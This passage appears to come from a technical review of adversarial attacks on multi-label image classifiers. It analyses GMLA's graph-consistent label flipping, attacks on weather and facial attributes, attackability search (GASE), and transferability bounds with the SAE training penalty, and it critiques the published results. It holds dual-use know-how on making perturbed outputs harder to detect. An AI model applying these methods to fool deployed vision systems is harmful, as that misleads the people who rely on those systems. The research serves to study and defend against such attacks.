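The result depends on the picture. Suppose the classifier reports a car and nothing else. In the VOC graph, "car" belongs to "motor vehicle", then "wheeled vehicle", "vehicle", "conveyance" and "instrumentality". To remove "car", the attacker has to turn off all six labels. If there is also a bicycle in the picture, "wheeled vehicle" still has a child that is on, so only "car" and "motor vehicle" have to change. If the target is "vehicle" itself, the search also goes down and turns off "car" and "bicycle". (The published pseudocode departs from this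 description. In the picture with the bicycle, it would turn off "wheeled vehicle" as well, because it stops counting "bicycle" as a sufficient reason to keep it. The software may differ.)

The graph can also be wrong about how labels relate. "Bus" and "train" are under "public transport", which is beside "vehicle" in the tree, not below it. An attacker who follows the graph could therefore turn off "vehicle" and leave "bus" on, which a person would notice at once.

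### Protecting the rest with a single projection

Let g be the gradient of the loss on the expanded set of target labels, and h the gradient of the summed loss on all the others. GMLA should raise the first loss and keep the second where it is. To first order, the second loss stays the same if the perturbation is at right angles to h. The matrix

P = I − h hᵀ / ‖h‖²

removes the part of any vector that lies along h. GMLA takes the sign of g, as FGSM does, and then projects and rescales it:

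r = ε · P sign(g) / ‖P sign(g)‖∞

It repeats such steps with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adds momentum and adapts its step size. The formula is a shortcut that doesn't give the best step satisfying the same condition. The best step would move nearly every pixel value by the full ε, but the formula moves only the value with the largest projected change that far.

Mahmood and Elhamifar use the projection only when the two gradients conflict strongly, with a cosine of −0.85 or below in their OpenImages experiments. Otherwise they scale the gradients to the same length and add them. As printed, the rule uses the cosine between the gradients of the two losses. A negative value would then mean that raising the target loss lowers the protected loss, so the two goals would not conflict. The rule makes sense if the cosine is between the gradients of the two terms of MLA-C, the first of which has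 a minus sign.

This method needs two gradients per update, however many labels there are, while JMA and ML-DP need one gradient per label. With 9,600 labels, it therefore takes much less computation. But the projection imposes a single condition on all the protected labels together, so one label's loss can rise as long as another's falls.

Suppose the attacker wants to turn on "night" in the street photograph while keeping "rain" off and "car" on, and follows the projected gradient rather than its sign. Moving in a straight line from the original picture raises the logit of "night" by 0.50 per unit, "rain" by 0.30 and "car" by 0.16. The classifier's growing certainty about "car" offsets its loss of certainty about "rain". When "night" reaches its threshold, "rain" is at −0.20, so the output is still what the attacker wants. If the attacker continues to make "night" more certain, "rain" turns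 on once "night" reaches +0.33.

Recomputing the gradients after each small step would help in this example, where the two protected labels start with a total loss of 0.39. A label at its threshold has a loss of 0.69, so neither label could flip if the total stayed at 0.39. With many labels, a constant total no longer guarantees this. If 9,599 absent labels each have a probability of 0.001, their total loss is 9.6, so up to 13 of them could flip without raising the total, provided the others become more certain. Errors in the first-order approximation can cause more to flip.

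A later paper, *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025), uses perturbations that each apply to many images and gives each protected label its own penalty. The penalty takes effect only if the prediction for that label flips.

### Results on VOC and NUS-WIDE

Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked three kinds of classifier: ML-GCN; ASL, a convolutional network trained with the asymmetric loss of Ben-Baruch and colleagues; and ML-Decoder, which uses attention to produce the label scores. They limited the perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 0.01, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1.

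The naive success rate counts every picture in which all the target labels flipped. The consistency-based success rate counts only those in which the resulting output also agrees with the graph. The table shows both rates for one target label.

| Dataset and classifier | Naive: MLA-U | MLA-C | GMLA | Consistent: MLA-U | MLA-C | GMLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ML-GCN | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 75.5% | 68.9% | 99.4% |
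| VOC, ASL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% |
| VOC, ML-Decoder | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 66.2% | 50.6% | 96.2% |
| NUS-WIDE, ML-GCN | 99.7% | 96.4% | 99.2% | 43.5% | 27.4% | 95.8% |
| NUS-WIDE, ASL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 35.5% | 96.1% |
| NUS-WIDE, ML-Decoder | 98.8% | 73.6% | 95.1% | 56.4% | 30.4% | 84.9% |

All three attacks could easily flip one label in nearly every case, but they differed when the resulting labels also had to be consistent. MLA-U did better than MLA-C in every row, which Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute to positive correlations the model has learned between related labels. Turning off the target label also turns off some related labels, unless the attacker keeps them fixed.

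A fourth attack, MLA-LP, flipped the target in 56.1% of the VOC images against ML-GCN but reached a consistent output in only 6.7%. When it worked, it disturbed only 0.1% of unrelated labels.

GMLA's results changed little with more target labels. For ML-GCN on VOC, its consistency-based success rate was 98.4% with two targets and 97.9% with three. The rate was lowest for ML-Decoder on NUS-WIDE, where it fell to 81.5% with three.

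GMLA does not clearly protect unrelated labels better than MLA-C on VOC or NUS-WIDE. For ML-GCN on VOC, 4.9% of unrelated labels flipped with MLA-U, 3.0% with MLA-C and 2.7% with GMLA. On NUS-WIDE, the shares were 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.5%. On average, GMLA flipped nearly one unrelated label per picture on VOC and about half a label on NUS-WIDE. Under both success rates, an attack that flips unrelated labels can still count as a success if the output agrees with the graph. For example, in a picture of a car, a person and a dog, an attack that turned off "car" and all its parents, and also "person", would count as a complete success because the dog keeps "organism" on.

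Mahmood and Elhamifar also tested whether perturbations computed on one VOC classifier worked on the other two, using only pictures where the attack had succeeded on the first. GMLA transferred best by both success rates, and MLA-LP did not transfer. For this test they scaled the perturbations up to a budget of 0.1, which is ten times the budget in the table and allows any pixel value to change by up to 25 levels out of 255. The test therefore doesn't show how well perturbations at the table's budget would transfer.

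### The collapse of MLA-C on OpenImages

On OpenImages, with an ASL classifier and a budget of 0.05, MLA-C's success fell sharply as the number of target labels rose from one to five. MLA-LP found no solutions. GMLA kept a naive success rate of at least 96.5% throughout.

GMLA expands MLA-C's target list and replaces its protecting loss with a projection. To separate the effects of these two changes, Mahmood and Elhamifar tested versions of the attack with parts removed. One version used the expanded list and left all other labels free. Another used the same list but protected the other labels with MLA-C's loss. The table gives the consistency-based success rate for one to five targets and, in the last two columns, the share of unrelated labels that flipped.

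| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Unrelated, 1 target | Unrelated, 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded list, rest free | 99.7% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 82.1% | 0.53% | 0.88% |
| Expanded list, plain loss on the rest | 90.9% | 46.6% | 19.5% | 13.1% | 8.8% | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| Full GMLA | 99.6% | 93.8% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 82.0% | 0.32% | 0.06% |

The plain protecting loss caused the collapse in success, which fell to 8.8% at five targets even with the related labels left out of the protected set. Contradictory demands such as "vehicle off, car on" therefore cannot be the only source of the conflict. The low average for side effects at five targets is not very informative, because it covers only the few attacks that succeeded.

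The first and last rows are nearly identical except at two targets. The expanded list therefore produces most of the consistency, and the projection mainly limits the side effects. With five targets, the projection reduced the number of flipped unrelated labels from about 84 to about 6, but with one target about 31 still flipped. Mahmood and Elhamifar don't explain why GMLA disturbs fewer unrelated labels when it has more targets, and its high success rate rules out the explanation that applies to the plain loss.

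Reserving GMLA's projection for stronger conflicts lowered both the success rate and the number of unrelated flips. So the projection attacks the targets better than adding the two rescaled gradients does, but it protects the other labels less well.

These consistency figures warrant some caution. The target sets were drawn at random, with half the labels from the ends of the hierarchy and the rest from outside it. Labels outside the hierarchy have no relatives, so they can't cause an inconsistency. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points for GMLA at five targets.

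### Does the measure favour GMLA?

GMLA receives the graph that defines consistency, but MLA-U and MLA-C don't, so a large gap between them is to be expected. The gap shows that attacks which ignore the hierarchy often violate it, but not that GMLA finds better perturbations.

An earlier version of the work, *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022), had no projection. They ran MLA-U and MLA-C, each with and without the expanded target list, and checked consistency either in the part of the graph around the target or in the whole graph. The table shows success rates for ML-GCN with one target label and a budget of 0.004.

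| Attack | VOC, naive | VOC, consistent near the target | VOC, consistent everywhere | NUS-WIDE, consistent everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA-U | 100% | 62.7% | 28.1% | 4.8% |
| MLA-C | 99.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 15.5% |
| MLA-U with expanded list | 100% | 95.6% | 55.0% | 15.7% |
| MLA-C with expanded list | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

On VOC, giving MLA-C the right list of labels raised its success rate from 5.1% to 100%. The plain protecting loss was good enough on both datasets, and the projection was needed only with thousands of labels.

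Results also depend heavily on how much of the label graph is checked for consistency. MLA-U with the expanded list scored 95.6% when the check covered only the labels around the target, but 55.0% when it covered the whole graph, because the attack also changed labels elsewhere in ways that broke the hierarchy. In one image, an attack on "boat" also turned off "person" but left "organism" on.

MLA-C's consistency-based success for ML-GCN on VOC was 5.1% in the 2022 version and 68.9% in the later one. The choice of target labels may explain the gap. In 2022 Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked labels that the classifier reported as present, while the later figures average over all possible target labels. If these include absent labels, some attacks had to turn a label on, and consistency as defined in writing is easier to achieve in that case. The budgets also differed, but that probably isn't the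 reason, because the target had already flipped in 99.1% of the images at the lower budget.

According to that definition, a broader label may be on only if at least one of its children is on. Mahmood and Elhamifar add that the parent must be off if all its children are off, which is equivalent. The condition rules out "vehicle" being on with no specific kind of vehicle on, but it allows "car" to be on with "vehicle" off, the contradiction they use to motivate the attack. GMLA's search avoids that contradiction when it turns "vehicle" off, but a test that follows the definition literally wouldn't detect it in another attack's output.

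The condition they wrote down is also the less reliable of the two. Every car is a vehicle, but some vehicles are not any of the kinds on the label list. This causes no trouble on VOC as long as the added labels cover only the original 20 object classes. A clean photograph of an unusual vehicle could fail the test on a larger dataset.

Tondi and colleagues required every label to match a chosen target output, so their measure doesn't depend on the graph. GMLA did poorly on it, reaching the full target in 31% of VOC 2012 pictures with ResNet50, 16% with ViT-B/16 and 9% with CLIP. On Inception v3, 87.4% of the individual labels matched the target after the attack, slightly fewer than the 89% that would have matched without it.

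This test is biased against GMLA because it counts a single side effect as a failure, and GMLA only protects the other labels approximately. Many of the targets also required turning labels on, and GMLA's search has no rule for doing that. GMLA did better on NUS-WIDE when the task was to turn every label off, though this task also required fewer changes, 2.9 per picture instead of 4.4.

JMA succeeded on NUS-WIDE without a graph because Tondi and colleagues had chosen outputs that were already consistent. In general, an attacker could use the graph search to choose consistent target labels and a more precise method to compute the perturbation. This combination would probably do better than GMLA when there are tens of labels. But computing a gradient for every label takes a lot of computation when there are thousands, so GMLA has an advantage there because it computes only two gradients per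 update.

### Relations that the graph leaves out

The graph contains only relations between broader and narrower categories. It leaves out tendencies in the data, such as rain appearing with clouds, so a photograph of rain on a sunny day would not violate it.

*Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026) gives examples of other links between MS-COCO labels. "Vase" and "potted plant" often occur together, "bear" and "teddy bear" share part of their meaning, and "carrot" and "orange" have similar colours. None of these pairs is a category and one of its members, so GMLA would treat the two labels as unrelated. It would try to hold "potted plant" fixed while turning off "vase", even if the classifier links the two closely.

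The hierarchy doesn't help with the labels in the street photograph, because "night", "rain", "sunny" and "car" are not kinds of one another. The expanded list is therefore the same as the original, and a sunny, rainy night would pass the consistency check. Mahmood and Elhamifar note that the graph could include other WordNet relations, such as opposites. "Day" and "night" would then exclude each other, but the search would have to change, because turning "day" off would require turning "night" on, and the existing search only turns labels off.

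Tendencies for labels to occur together are harder to build in, because there is no clear point at which breaking them makes an output inconsistent. A street with a car and no people is less common than one with both, but it isn't suspicious. Mahmood and Elhamifar distinguish their attack, GMLA, from earlier context-aware attacks, which change a label together with the labels that usually occur alongside it. Those attacks are designed to make the output look likely, whereas GMLA is designed to keep it free of contradictions, and an output can easily meet one standard without meeting the other.

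## Lighting, weather and other attributes

In a request such as "make it night and rainy, keep the car", "car" names an object in one part of the picture, while "night" and "rain" are attributes of the whole scene. Tondi and colleagues give a similar example in their account of attacks on networks with output encoding, where the attacker turns "night" on but "rain" off. They use it to explain why single-label attacks don't carry over to multi-label classifiers. They never test the example, and their results on VOC 2012, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE don't separate scene labels from object labels.

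Their version may be the harder of the two, since the classifier's scores for "night" and "rain" in the street photograph are much easier to move in the same direction than in opposite directions.

### Changing the prediction or changing the weather

In the attacks described so far, the picture still shows a sunny day, so the labels "night" and "rain" are errors. An attacker can also change the light or weather in the picture itself to make the classifier miss the car. "Night" and "rain" are then correct, and the missing car is the only error. This falls outside the formal definition of an attack because the true labels for light or weather change, and only the true object labels stay the same.

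In *Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) altered a natural property of a picture, added faint noise, and adjusted both until the classifier was wrong about something else. On CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, they changed how much the person smiled to fool a classifier that predicted gender. They also rotated or rescaled pictures of digits, clothes and tissue samples. None of their tests changed light or weather, but the logic is the same, because a person would agree that changing the smile doesn't change the gender.

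Altering the smile or applying rotation lowered accuracy far less than adding noise. An ordinary classifier predicted gender correctly in about 96% of the CelebA pictures. An earlier attack that alters only the smile lowered this to 88%, PGD noise with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 lowered it to 10%, and the combined attack lowered it to 8%. On pictures of clothes, rotation alone lowered accuracy from 93% to 75%, noise alone to 7%, and both together to 1%.

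Other attacks change the weather in a picture. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) adds rain streaks in an optimised pattern, which fooled image classifiers more often than ordinary rain covering the same area. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to shape synthetic fog over remote-sensing images. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) optimises raindrops and illumination together against vision-language models, which match pictures to text. One of its tasks is to recognise 30 kinds of object from MS-COCO. All three attacks aim to make the model misidentify something other than the weather. If the model also had a weather label, it would be correct to change that label, because the altered picture shows different weather.

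### What sets attributes apart

An attribute such as "night" depends on the whole picture, which can make it harder to attack. Suppose a classifier assigned the label "night" only when the average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.3. A street with an average brightness of 0.5 would have to darken by more than 0.2. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.01, the average can fall by at most 0.01, however many pixels the picture has. A perturbation large enough to flip the label would visibly darken the street and make it look more like evening.

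Trained networks respond to fine patterns as well as overall brightness, and a faint perturbation can imitate those patterns. The "night" label is therefore easier to flip in a network that relies more on fine detail and less on brightness.

Weather labels also share cues. *A-BDD* (2024) presents driving images with synthetic weather, which often combine features of fog and rain, such as reflections, puddles and an overcast sky. For many of these images, it is hard to say which of the two a weather classifier should report. A classifier that relies on these shared cues will probably have coupled gradients for "fog" and "rain", so an attack that turns on "rain" would tend to turn on "fog" too. "Car" depends on different cues in a smaller area, so an attacker who wants to add only "rain" may find it harder to keep "fog" off than to keep "car" on.

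Finally, some attributes exclude each other. Day and night do by definition, and sun and rain usually do, although it sometimes rains while the sun shines. Fog and rain often coincide. Datasets can settle such cases by convention. The driving dataset *BDD100K* (2018) has image-level tags for six weather conditions, six scene types and three times of day. *Robust Onion* (2026) lists the weather conditions as clear, partly cloudy, overcast, rainy, snowy and foggy, and the times as daytime, night, and dawn or dusk, with "undefined" for the remaining images.

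With one tag from each group, there are 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 possible descriptions of a picture. A classifier with a separate sigmoid for each of the 15 tags can produce 2^15 = 32,768 outputs, and 99.7% of them break the convention, for example by tagging the same picture as clear, rainy, snowy, night and daytime.

### Separate sigmoids or one softmax for the weather

A designer can rule out such outputs by using one softmax for each group. To see how this affects an attacker, suppose the classifier gives an image of a sunny street logits of +2 for "sunny" and −1 for "rainy". Suppose also that the gradients of the two logits each have length 1 and their dot product is −0.5, so raising one logit lowers the other. The table shows the shortest perturbation for three goals.

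| Classifier and goal | Length | sunny | rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoids, "rainy" on, "sunny" free | 1.00 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Sigmoids, "rainy" on, "sunny" off | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, "rainy" level with "sunny" | 1.73 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

With sigmoids, the smallest perturbation that turns on "rainy" leaves "sunny" on as well. A softmax cannot produce this contradiction, because its answer changes only once the attacker has closed the whole gap of 3 between the logits.

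But an attacker who wanted a consistent answer anyway is better off with the softmax, which accepts any logits as long as "rainy" is the highest. Any logits that turn "rainy" on and the other weather labels off also meet this condition. So with the same logits and gradients, the softmax never requires a longer perturbation for a consistent change of weather. It also removes the contradictions that might have given the attack away. (A network trained with a softmax would have different logits, so a real comparison could come out either way.)

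Tondi and colleagues mention a more general way to exclude impossible outputs, in which the designer lists the allowed combinations and the list works somewhat like an error-correcting code. For the BDD100K tags, the list would have 108 entries, and JMA in its general form would need 107 constraints, one for each combination other than the target. With a softmax for each group, 12 constraints are enough, because the target tags only have to score higher than five other weather conditions, five other scenes and two other times of day. Tondi and colleagues allow every combination in their own multi-label experiments, so they do not test a restricted list.

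### Facial attributes on CelebA

The most detailed measurements of attribute attacks come from work on face images. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers for the 40 yes-or-no attributes in the CelebA dataset, such as "Young", "Big Nose" and "Wearing Hat". They compared 40 separate networks, one per attribute, with a single network for all 40.

The fast flipping attribute method copies the network's current scores, sets the attacked attribute's score to its threshold of zero, and changes the pixels to bring the network's output closer to this edited list. The list keeps the current scores of the other 39 attributes, but at the original picture these already match the network's output, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. The first step is therefore the same as if the other attributes were free to change. One version of the attack searches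 only along this first direction, while the other takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

The table shows how many correct decisions each version could flip on 1,000 training pictures. A flip counts only if the perturbed picture scores at least 0.95 on a measure of perceived similarity to the original. The Euclidean loss penalises the squared distance between the classifier's score and a label of +1 or −1.

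| Networks | Training loss | Correct decisions | Flipped, one direction | Flipped, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Euclidean | 36,210 | 36.6% | 59.7% |
| Separate | Softmax | 37,108 | 57.2% | 78.4% |
| Joint | Euclidean | 37,288 | 44.0% | 73.8% |

Some attributes were much easier to flip than others. On the separate networks with the Euclidean loss, Rozsa and colleagues could flip "Big Nose" and "Young" in most pictures, but they could not flip "Wavy Hair" or "Wearing Necklace" in any. On the joint network, they could flip almost every attribute.

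The resistance of "Wearing Necklace" probably reflects a weakness of the attack. Even without the similarity requirement, the small-step version failed on 34% of the correct decisions of these separate networks. Yet an unlimited change could replace any face with one that has the opposite attribute, and the networks must give both answers to some pictures, because they beat a constant guess on every attribute. The attack must therefore have got stuck, perhaps where the gradients were close to zero. The higher flip rates for the softmax loss fit this explanation. They also show that the joint network was easier to attack than separate networks trained with the same loss, but harder than separate networks trained with the softmax loss.

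### Which attributes drag others along

Rozsa and colleagues also recorded which other attributes changed. In one picture, turning off "Wearing Lipstick" on the joint network also turned off "Heavy Makeup" and "Attractive". Attacks on "Goatee", "Mustache" and "Sideburns" flipped "No Beard" in more than 70% of cases. "Goatee" and "No Beard" contradict each other, so the output was often consistent although the attack did not require it. The remaining cases probably include faces that the network gave both labels.

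On the separately trained networks, most perturbations for one attribute left the others unchanged, and only 26% of the perturbations for "Goatee" also flipped "No Beard". This supports the idea that separate networks are less strongly coupled than outputs with shared layers, though they are still coupled to some degree.

The effect on the joint network was one-sided, since attacks on "No Beard" did not flip "Goatee" nearly as often. The algebra of small steps predicts this. Let d_i be the length of the shortest perturbation that brings attribute i to its threshold, and let c be the size of the cosine between the gradients of i and j. If the attack on i pushes j towards its threshold, it flips j when

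c · d_i > d_j

Because c is at most 1, an attack on i can flip j only if j is closer to its threshold than i. On a single picture, therefore, an attack on i may flip j or an attack on j may flip i, but not both. In the street photograph, turning on "night" also turns on "rain", but turning on "rain" leaves "night" off. The results for beards would fit this pattern if scores for "No Beard" tend to be closer to the threshold than scores for "Goatee", but Rozsa and colleagues don't report these distances.

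CelebA has no labels for weather or time of day. The closest are "Blurry", which describes the whole picture, and "Pale Skin", which depends partly on brightness. Attacks on other attributes affected neither of them, but attacks on "Blurry" flipped "Attractive" in more than half of the pictures. If "night" behaved the same way, an attacker could easily keep it unchanged while attacking other labels, but attacking "night" itself would change other labels. Results for two attributes of cropped faces are only weak evidence of how labels would behave in street scenes.

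### Attributes that move with the object

An attack on the object can also shift the predicted attributes. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) attacked a single-label classifier with repeated FGSM steps on three datasets, which describe each class by 85 to 359 attributes. They used a second model to predict attributes from the features of the attacked pictures. For a clean picture of a painted bunting, this model predicted "red belly" and "blue head". After the attack, the classifier labelled the bird a herring gull, and the second model predicted a white belly and a white head. For most attacked pictures, the predicted attributes were closer to those of the wrong class than to those of the right one.

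This result is partly built into the method. The second model chooses the class whose attributes are nearest to the predicted ones, so a picture that it misclassifies must have moved nearer to the wrong class, at least when all the attributes are counted. Gulshad and colleagues compared only the 20% of attributes that changed most. They also measured distances, which don't show how many attributes would have crossed a threshold. A bird's species determines the colour of its belly, whereas a car can appear in any weather or light, so an attack on "car" would probably disturb "night" much less.

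Attacks on concept bottleneck models, which predict attributes first and compute the class from them, can do the opposite, changing the attributes and keeping the object. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) introduced attacks that erase predicted attributes or add new ones. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes these attacks as altering the attributes but not the class, and presents an attack that does the reverse. This attack runs PGD on the class. If a step is about to flip an attribute, the attack cancels or partly reverses the changes to the pixels responsible.

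A bottleneck model computes the class from the attributes, so an attack that changes the attributes but not the class can only make attribute changes that still produce the same class. A street classifier with separate outputs for "night" and "car" doesn't have this restriction, so changing "night" without changing "car" should be easier.

### Scene labels and driving pictures

NUS-WIDE's 81 labels include scene labels such as "nighttime" and "clouds", but not "rain". At its larger step sizes, JMA reached all of its targets on this dataset, each of which changed ten randomly chosen labels. "Nighttime" would be among the ten by chance in about 25 of the 200 pictures, so JMA must have set it as intended in those pictures and kept the other 71 labels fixed. This is indirect evidence that an attacker can change a lighting label precisely. But Tondi and colleagues didn't select pictures with cars,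 and the other nine changes were random.

Driving datasets with weather and time-of-day tags, such as BDD100K, would allow a direct test. A literature search up to October 2026 found no attack on the BDD100K tags, though one may exist. The closest recent work has other aims. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tries to make driving models misunderstand facts or drive dangerously. *Adversarial Semantic and Label Perturbation Attack for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) lowers the overall performance of models that recognize pedestrian attributes, and describes itself as the first study of those models' security.

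The gap may exist partly because few researchers work on the classifiers themselves. *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (2026) calls weather classification from street-view images underexplored, because most work on bad weather deals with detecting or outlining objects.

A researcher could run the missing experiment by training a classifier on BDD100K with outputs for the 15 tags and the ten object categories. The test pictures would show a car on a clear day, and the classifier would have to get all 25 labels right before the attack. The attacker would turn on "night" and "rainy", turn off "daytime" and "clear", and try to keep the other 21 labels unchanged. A second run would start from rainy daytime pictures and target a clear night, as in the example of Tondi and colleagues. Comparing the two runs would show whether changing day to night is easier when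 the attack also adds rain than when it removes rain.

JMA, ML-CW and PGD should all run with the same limit on distortion. As a control, the researcher could flip four object labels that start equally far from their thresholds, to see whether attributes are harder to change than objects. Repeating the experiments with one softmax per group would test the effect of exclusion. Recording the cosines between the gradients would also show whether the weather labels are more strongly coupled to each other than to "car".

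The classifier's accuracy could limit the experiment. In *BDD100K*, a network was only about 50 to 60% accurate on weather and on scene. If a newer network did no better, and its errors on the two were independent, it would get both right in about 3,000 of the 10,000 validation pictures, and only some of those would show a car on a clear day. These would tend to be the pictures the classifier is most certain about, so the attack would look harder than it is on a typical picture.

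People would also have to judge whether the attacked pictures still show a clear day. An attack that targets "night" may succeed partly by darkening the picture, so it might change the apparent time of day as well as the prediction.

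## How many labels one perturbation can flip

JMA changed ten labels out of 20 that the experimenters had chosen in advance. An attacker who only wants to cause as much damage as possible doesn't have to choose any labels, and can flip whichever ones are easiest to flip together. Yang, Han and Zhang, in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, call the largest number of labels that an attacker can make wrong within a budget the attackability of the classifier on that picture:

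C*(x) = the maximum, over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε, of the number of labels i for which h_i(x + r) ≠ y_i

The size of the perturbation is measured by its L2 norm. The average of C* over many images gives a score for the classifier. When two classifiers are compared at the same perturbation budget, the one with the higher score is more vulnerable to attack.

In the street photograph, the logits are −3 for "night", −2 for "rain" and +1.2 for "car". If the gradients stay the same, turning "car" off takes a perturbation of length 1.20, turning "rain" on as well takes 2.05, and flipping all three labels takes 3.00. The attackability is therefore 0 for budgets below 1.20 and rises by 1 at each of these lengths. If the gradients were not coupled, flipping all three labels would take 3.80.

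### Searching for the largest set

An attacker can try every set of labels when there are only three, but 20 labels form over a million sets, and testing each one requires a targeted attack. Yang and colleagues classify the search as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

A greedy search builds the set one label at a time. In each round, it runs a separate attack for every label not yet in the set and adds one of those that lengthen the perturbation least. It stops when the perturbation reaches the budget. For ten labels out of 20, this takes 164 attacks. Yang and colleagues replace most of them with an estimate. Their method, Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE), computes for each remaining label

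d_i = |h_i(x + r)| / ‖∇h_i(x + r)‖

where h_i is now the label's score, with its threshold at zero, and r is the current perturbation. This is the first-order distance to the label's threshold. GASE adds a label with one of the smallest distances, runs a single PGD attack on the whole set, and recomputes the distances. Reaching ten labels takes nine attacks instead of 164. In the street photograph, GASE would add "car", then "rain", then "night", which is the best order at every budget.

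The greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least a quarter of the best possible value, where the value is the number of labels in the set minus the squared length of the perturbation. The guarantee does not apply to the number of flipped labels alone. Suppose the best set has 12 labels and a squared length of 4, for a value of 8. A greedy result with three labels and a squared length of 1 has a value of 2 and meets the guarantee. The value also depends on the pixel scale, since changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies the squared length by 65,025 and leaves the number of labels unchanged.

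A greedy search can fail in a simple case. Suppose one label flips after a step of length 1 in some direction, and two others flip after a step of length 2 in the opposite direction. With a budget of 2, a search that starts with the nearest label flips only one label, although two are possible.

In tests, GASE flipped about as many labels as the slower greedy search, and both flipped considerably more than three alternatives, especially at small budgets. One alternative added labels at random, another ranked them once by the size of the perturbation needed to flip each alone, and the third followed the direction that increased the total loss most. Of the four datasets, only VOC 2012 and Planet, a set of satellite pictures, contained images. In a later paper, the same researchers report that GASE flipped an average of 10.8 of the 20 VOC labels at a budget of 10, and 13.1 of the 17 Planet labels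 at a budget of 2. These averages are lower limits on how many labels an attack can flip, because a better search might flip more. An upper limit requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget can flip more than a given number of labels.

### How an attack on one label carries over to others

That later paper, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021), explains why a perturbation flips more labels in some classifiers than in others. It studies how far a perturbation aimed at one label also causes errors on other labels, and calls this transferability. The term more often refers to perturbations carrying over from one model to another.

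Their main result limits the expected loss on new pictures under the worst perturbation of size ε, written R(ε). For a linear classifier with one weight vector w_i per label, and leaving out a maximum over the weights that training could produce, the bound is

R(ε) ≤ R_train(ε) + √( (2/n) · I · E[(ℓ + Cε)²] )

R_train(ε) ≤ R_train(0) + E[C] · ε

Here n is the number of training pictures, R_train is the loss on those pictures, and ℓ is the loss on a clean picture. Three factors determine how much an attack can add:

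- The budget ε is the attacker's choice.
- The conditional mutual information I measures, roughly, how much the trained weights reveal about the particular pictures used in training. A classifier that memorises its training data has a high I, and one that learns general patterns has a low I.
- The transferability C is the largest length of Σ y_i w_i over any set of labels, where y_i is +1 for a present label and −1 for an absent one. It measures how much total loss a perturbation of length 1 can add when it pushes several labels towards the wrong answer together.

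For the street photograph, C is 2.53, using the gradients in place of the weight vectors. It would be 1.73 if the three gradients were at right angles, and 3 if one direction pushed all three labels equally well towards the wrong answer.

Label correlation affects I and C in opposite ways. A classifier that has learned that two labels go together has similar weight vectors for them. Each vector is then largely predictable from the other, which lowers Yang and colleagues' limit on I. This agrees with the common finding that using label correlation makes classifiers more accurate on clean images. But similar weight vectors also raise C, because a perturbation that flips one label tends to flip the other. In this theory, using label correlation therefore improves accuracy but also makes the classifier easier to attack.

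This conclusion has two caveats. The result is an upper bound, so a higher C raises the limit on the damage but doesn't prove that the damage is greater. The effect also depends on which labels are present. Similar weight vectors for "person" and "surfboard" help an attacker when both labels are present or both are absent, because one perturbation can then flip both. In a picture of a person without a surfboard, the attacker has to lower one score and raise the other, and the similarity makes that harder. If the street photograph had no car but the same gradients, C would fall from 2.53 to 1.90.

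### A penalty derived from the bound

To make classifiers harder to attack, Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. The simplest version penalises C itself, but C only covers the last layer and ignores how close each label is to its threshold. Their Soft Attackability Estimator (SAE) uses the gradients of the whole network instead:

φ(x) = the maximum, over all sets S of labels, of ‖ Σ_(i in S) ∇h_i(x) / h_i(x) ‖

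Each term has a length of 1/d_i, so labels close to their thresholds count most, and the sum is longer when the same direction flips several labels. For the street photograph, φ is 1.39, compared with 1.03 for uncoupled gradients. Unlike GASE, the estimator doesn't need a budget. The version used in training divides by an exponential of the label's margin instead of h_i, so that confidently wrong answers get the largest penalty.

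Yang and colleagues checked the estimator against GASE on five versions of each classifier, trained to be increasingly robust. Both measures put the five versions in the same order on all three datasets. Two unrelated measures would produce the same ranking of five versions only about once in 120 times, but this was an easy test because the versions differed in only one training setting.

The next table gives micro-F1 scores under attack. Micro-F1 combines precision and recall over all label decisions, so it does not count absent labels that the classifier correctly leaves off. Without an attack, the unprotected classifiers scored 0.83 on VOC 2012 and 0.82 on Planet. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and penalising it pushes the weights towards low rank.

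| Penalty in training | VOC 2012, ε = 0.1 | VOC 2012, ε = 1 | Planet, ε = 0.1 | Planet, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear norm of the weights | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Each label's gradient separately | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| C, last layer only | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| SAE | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

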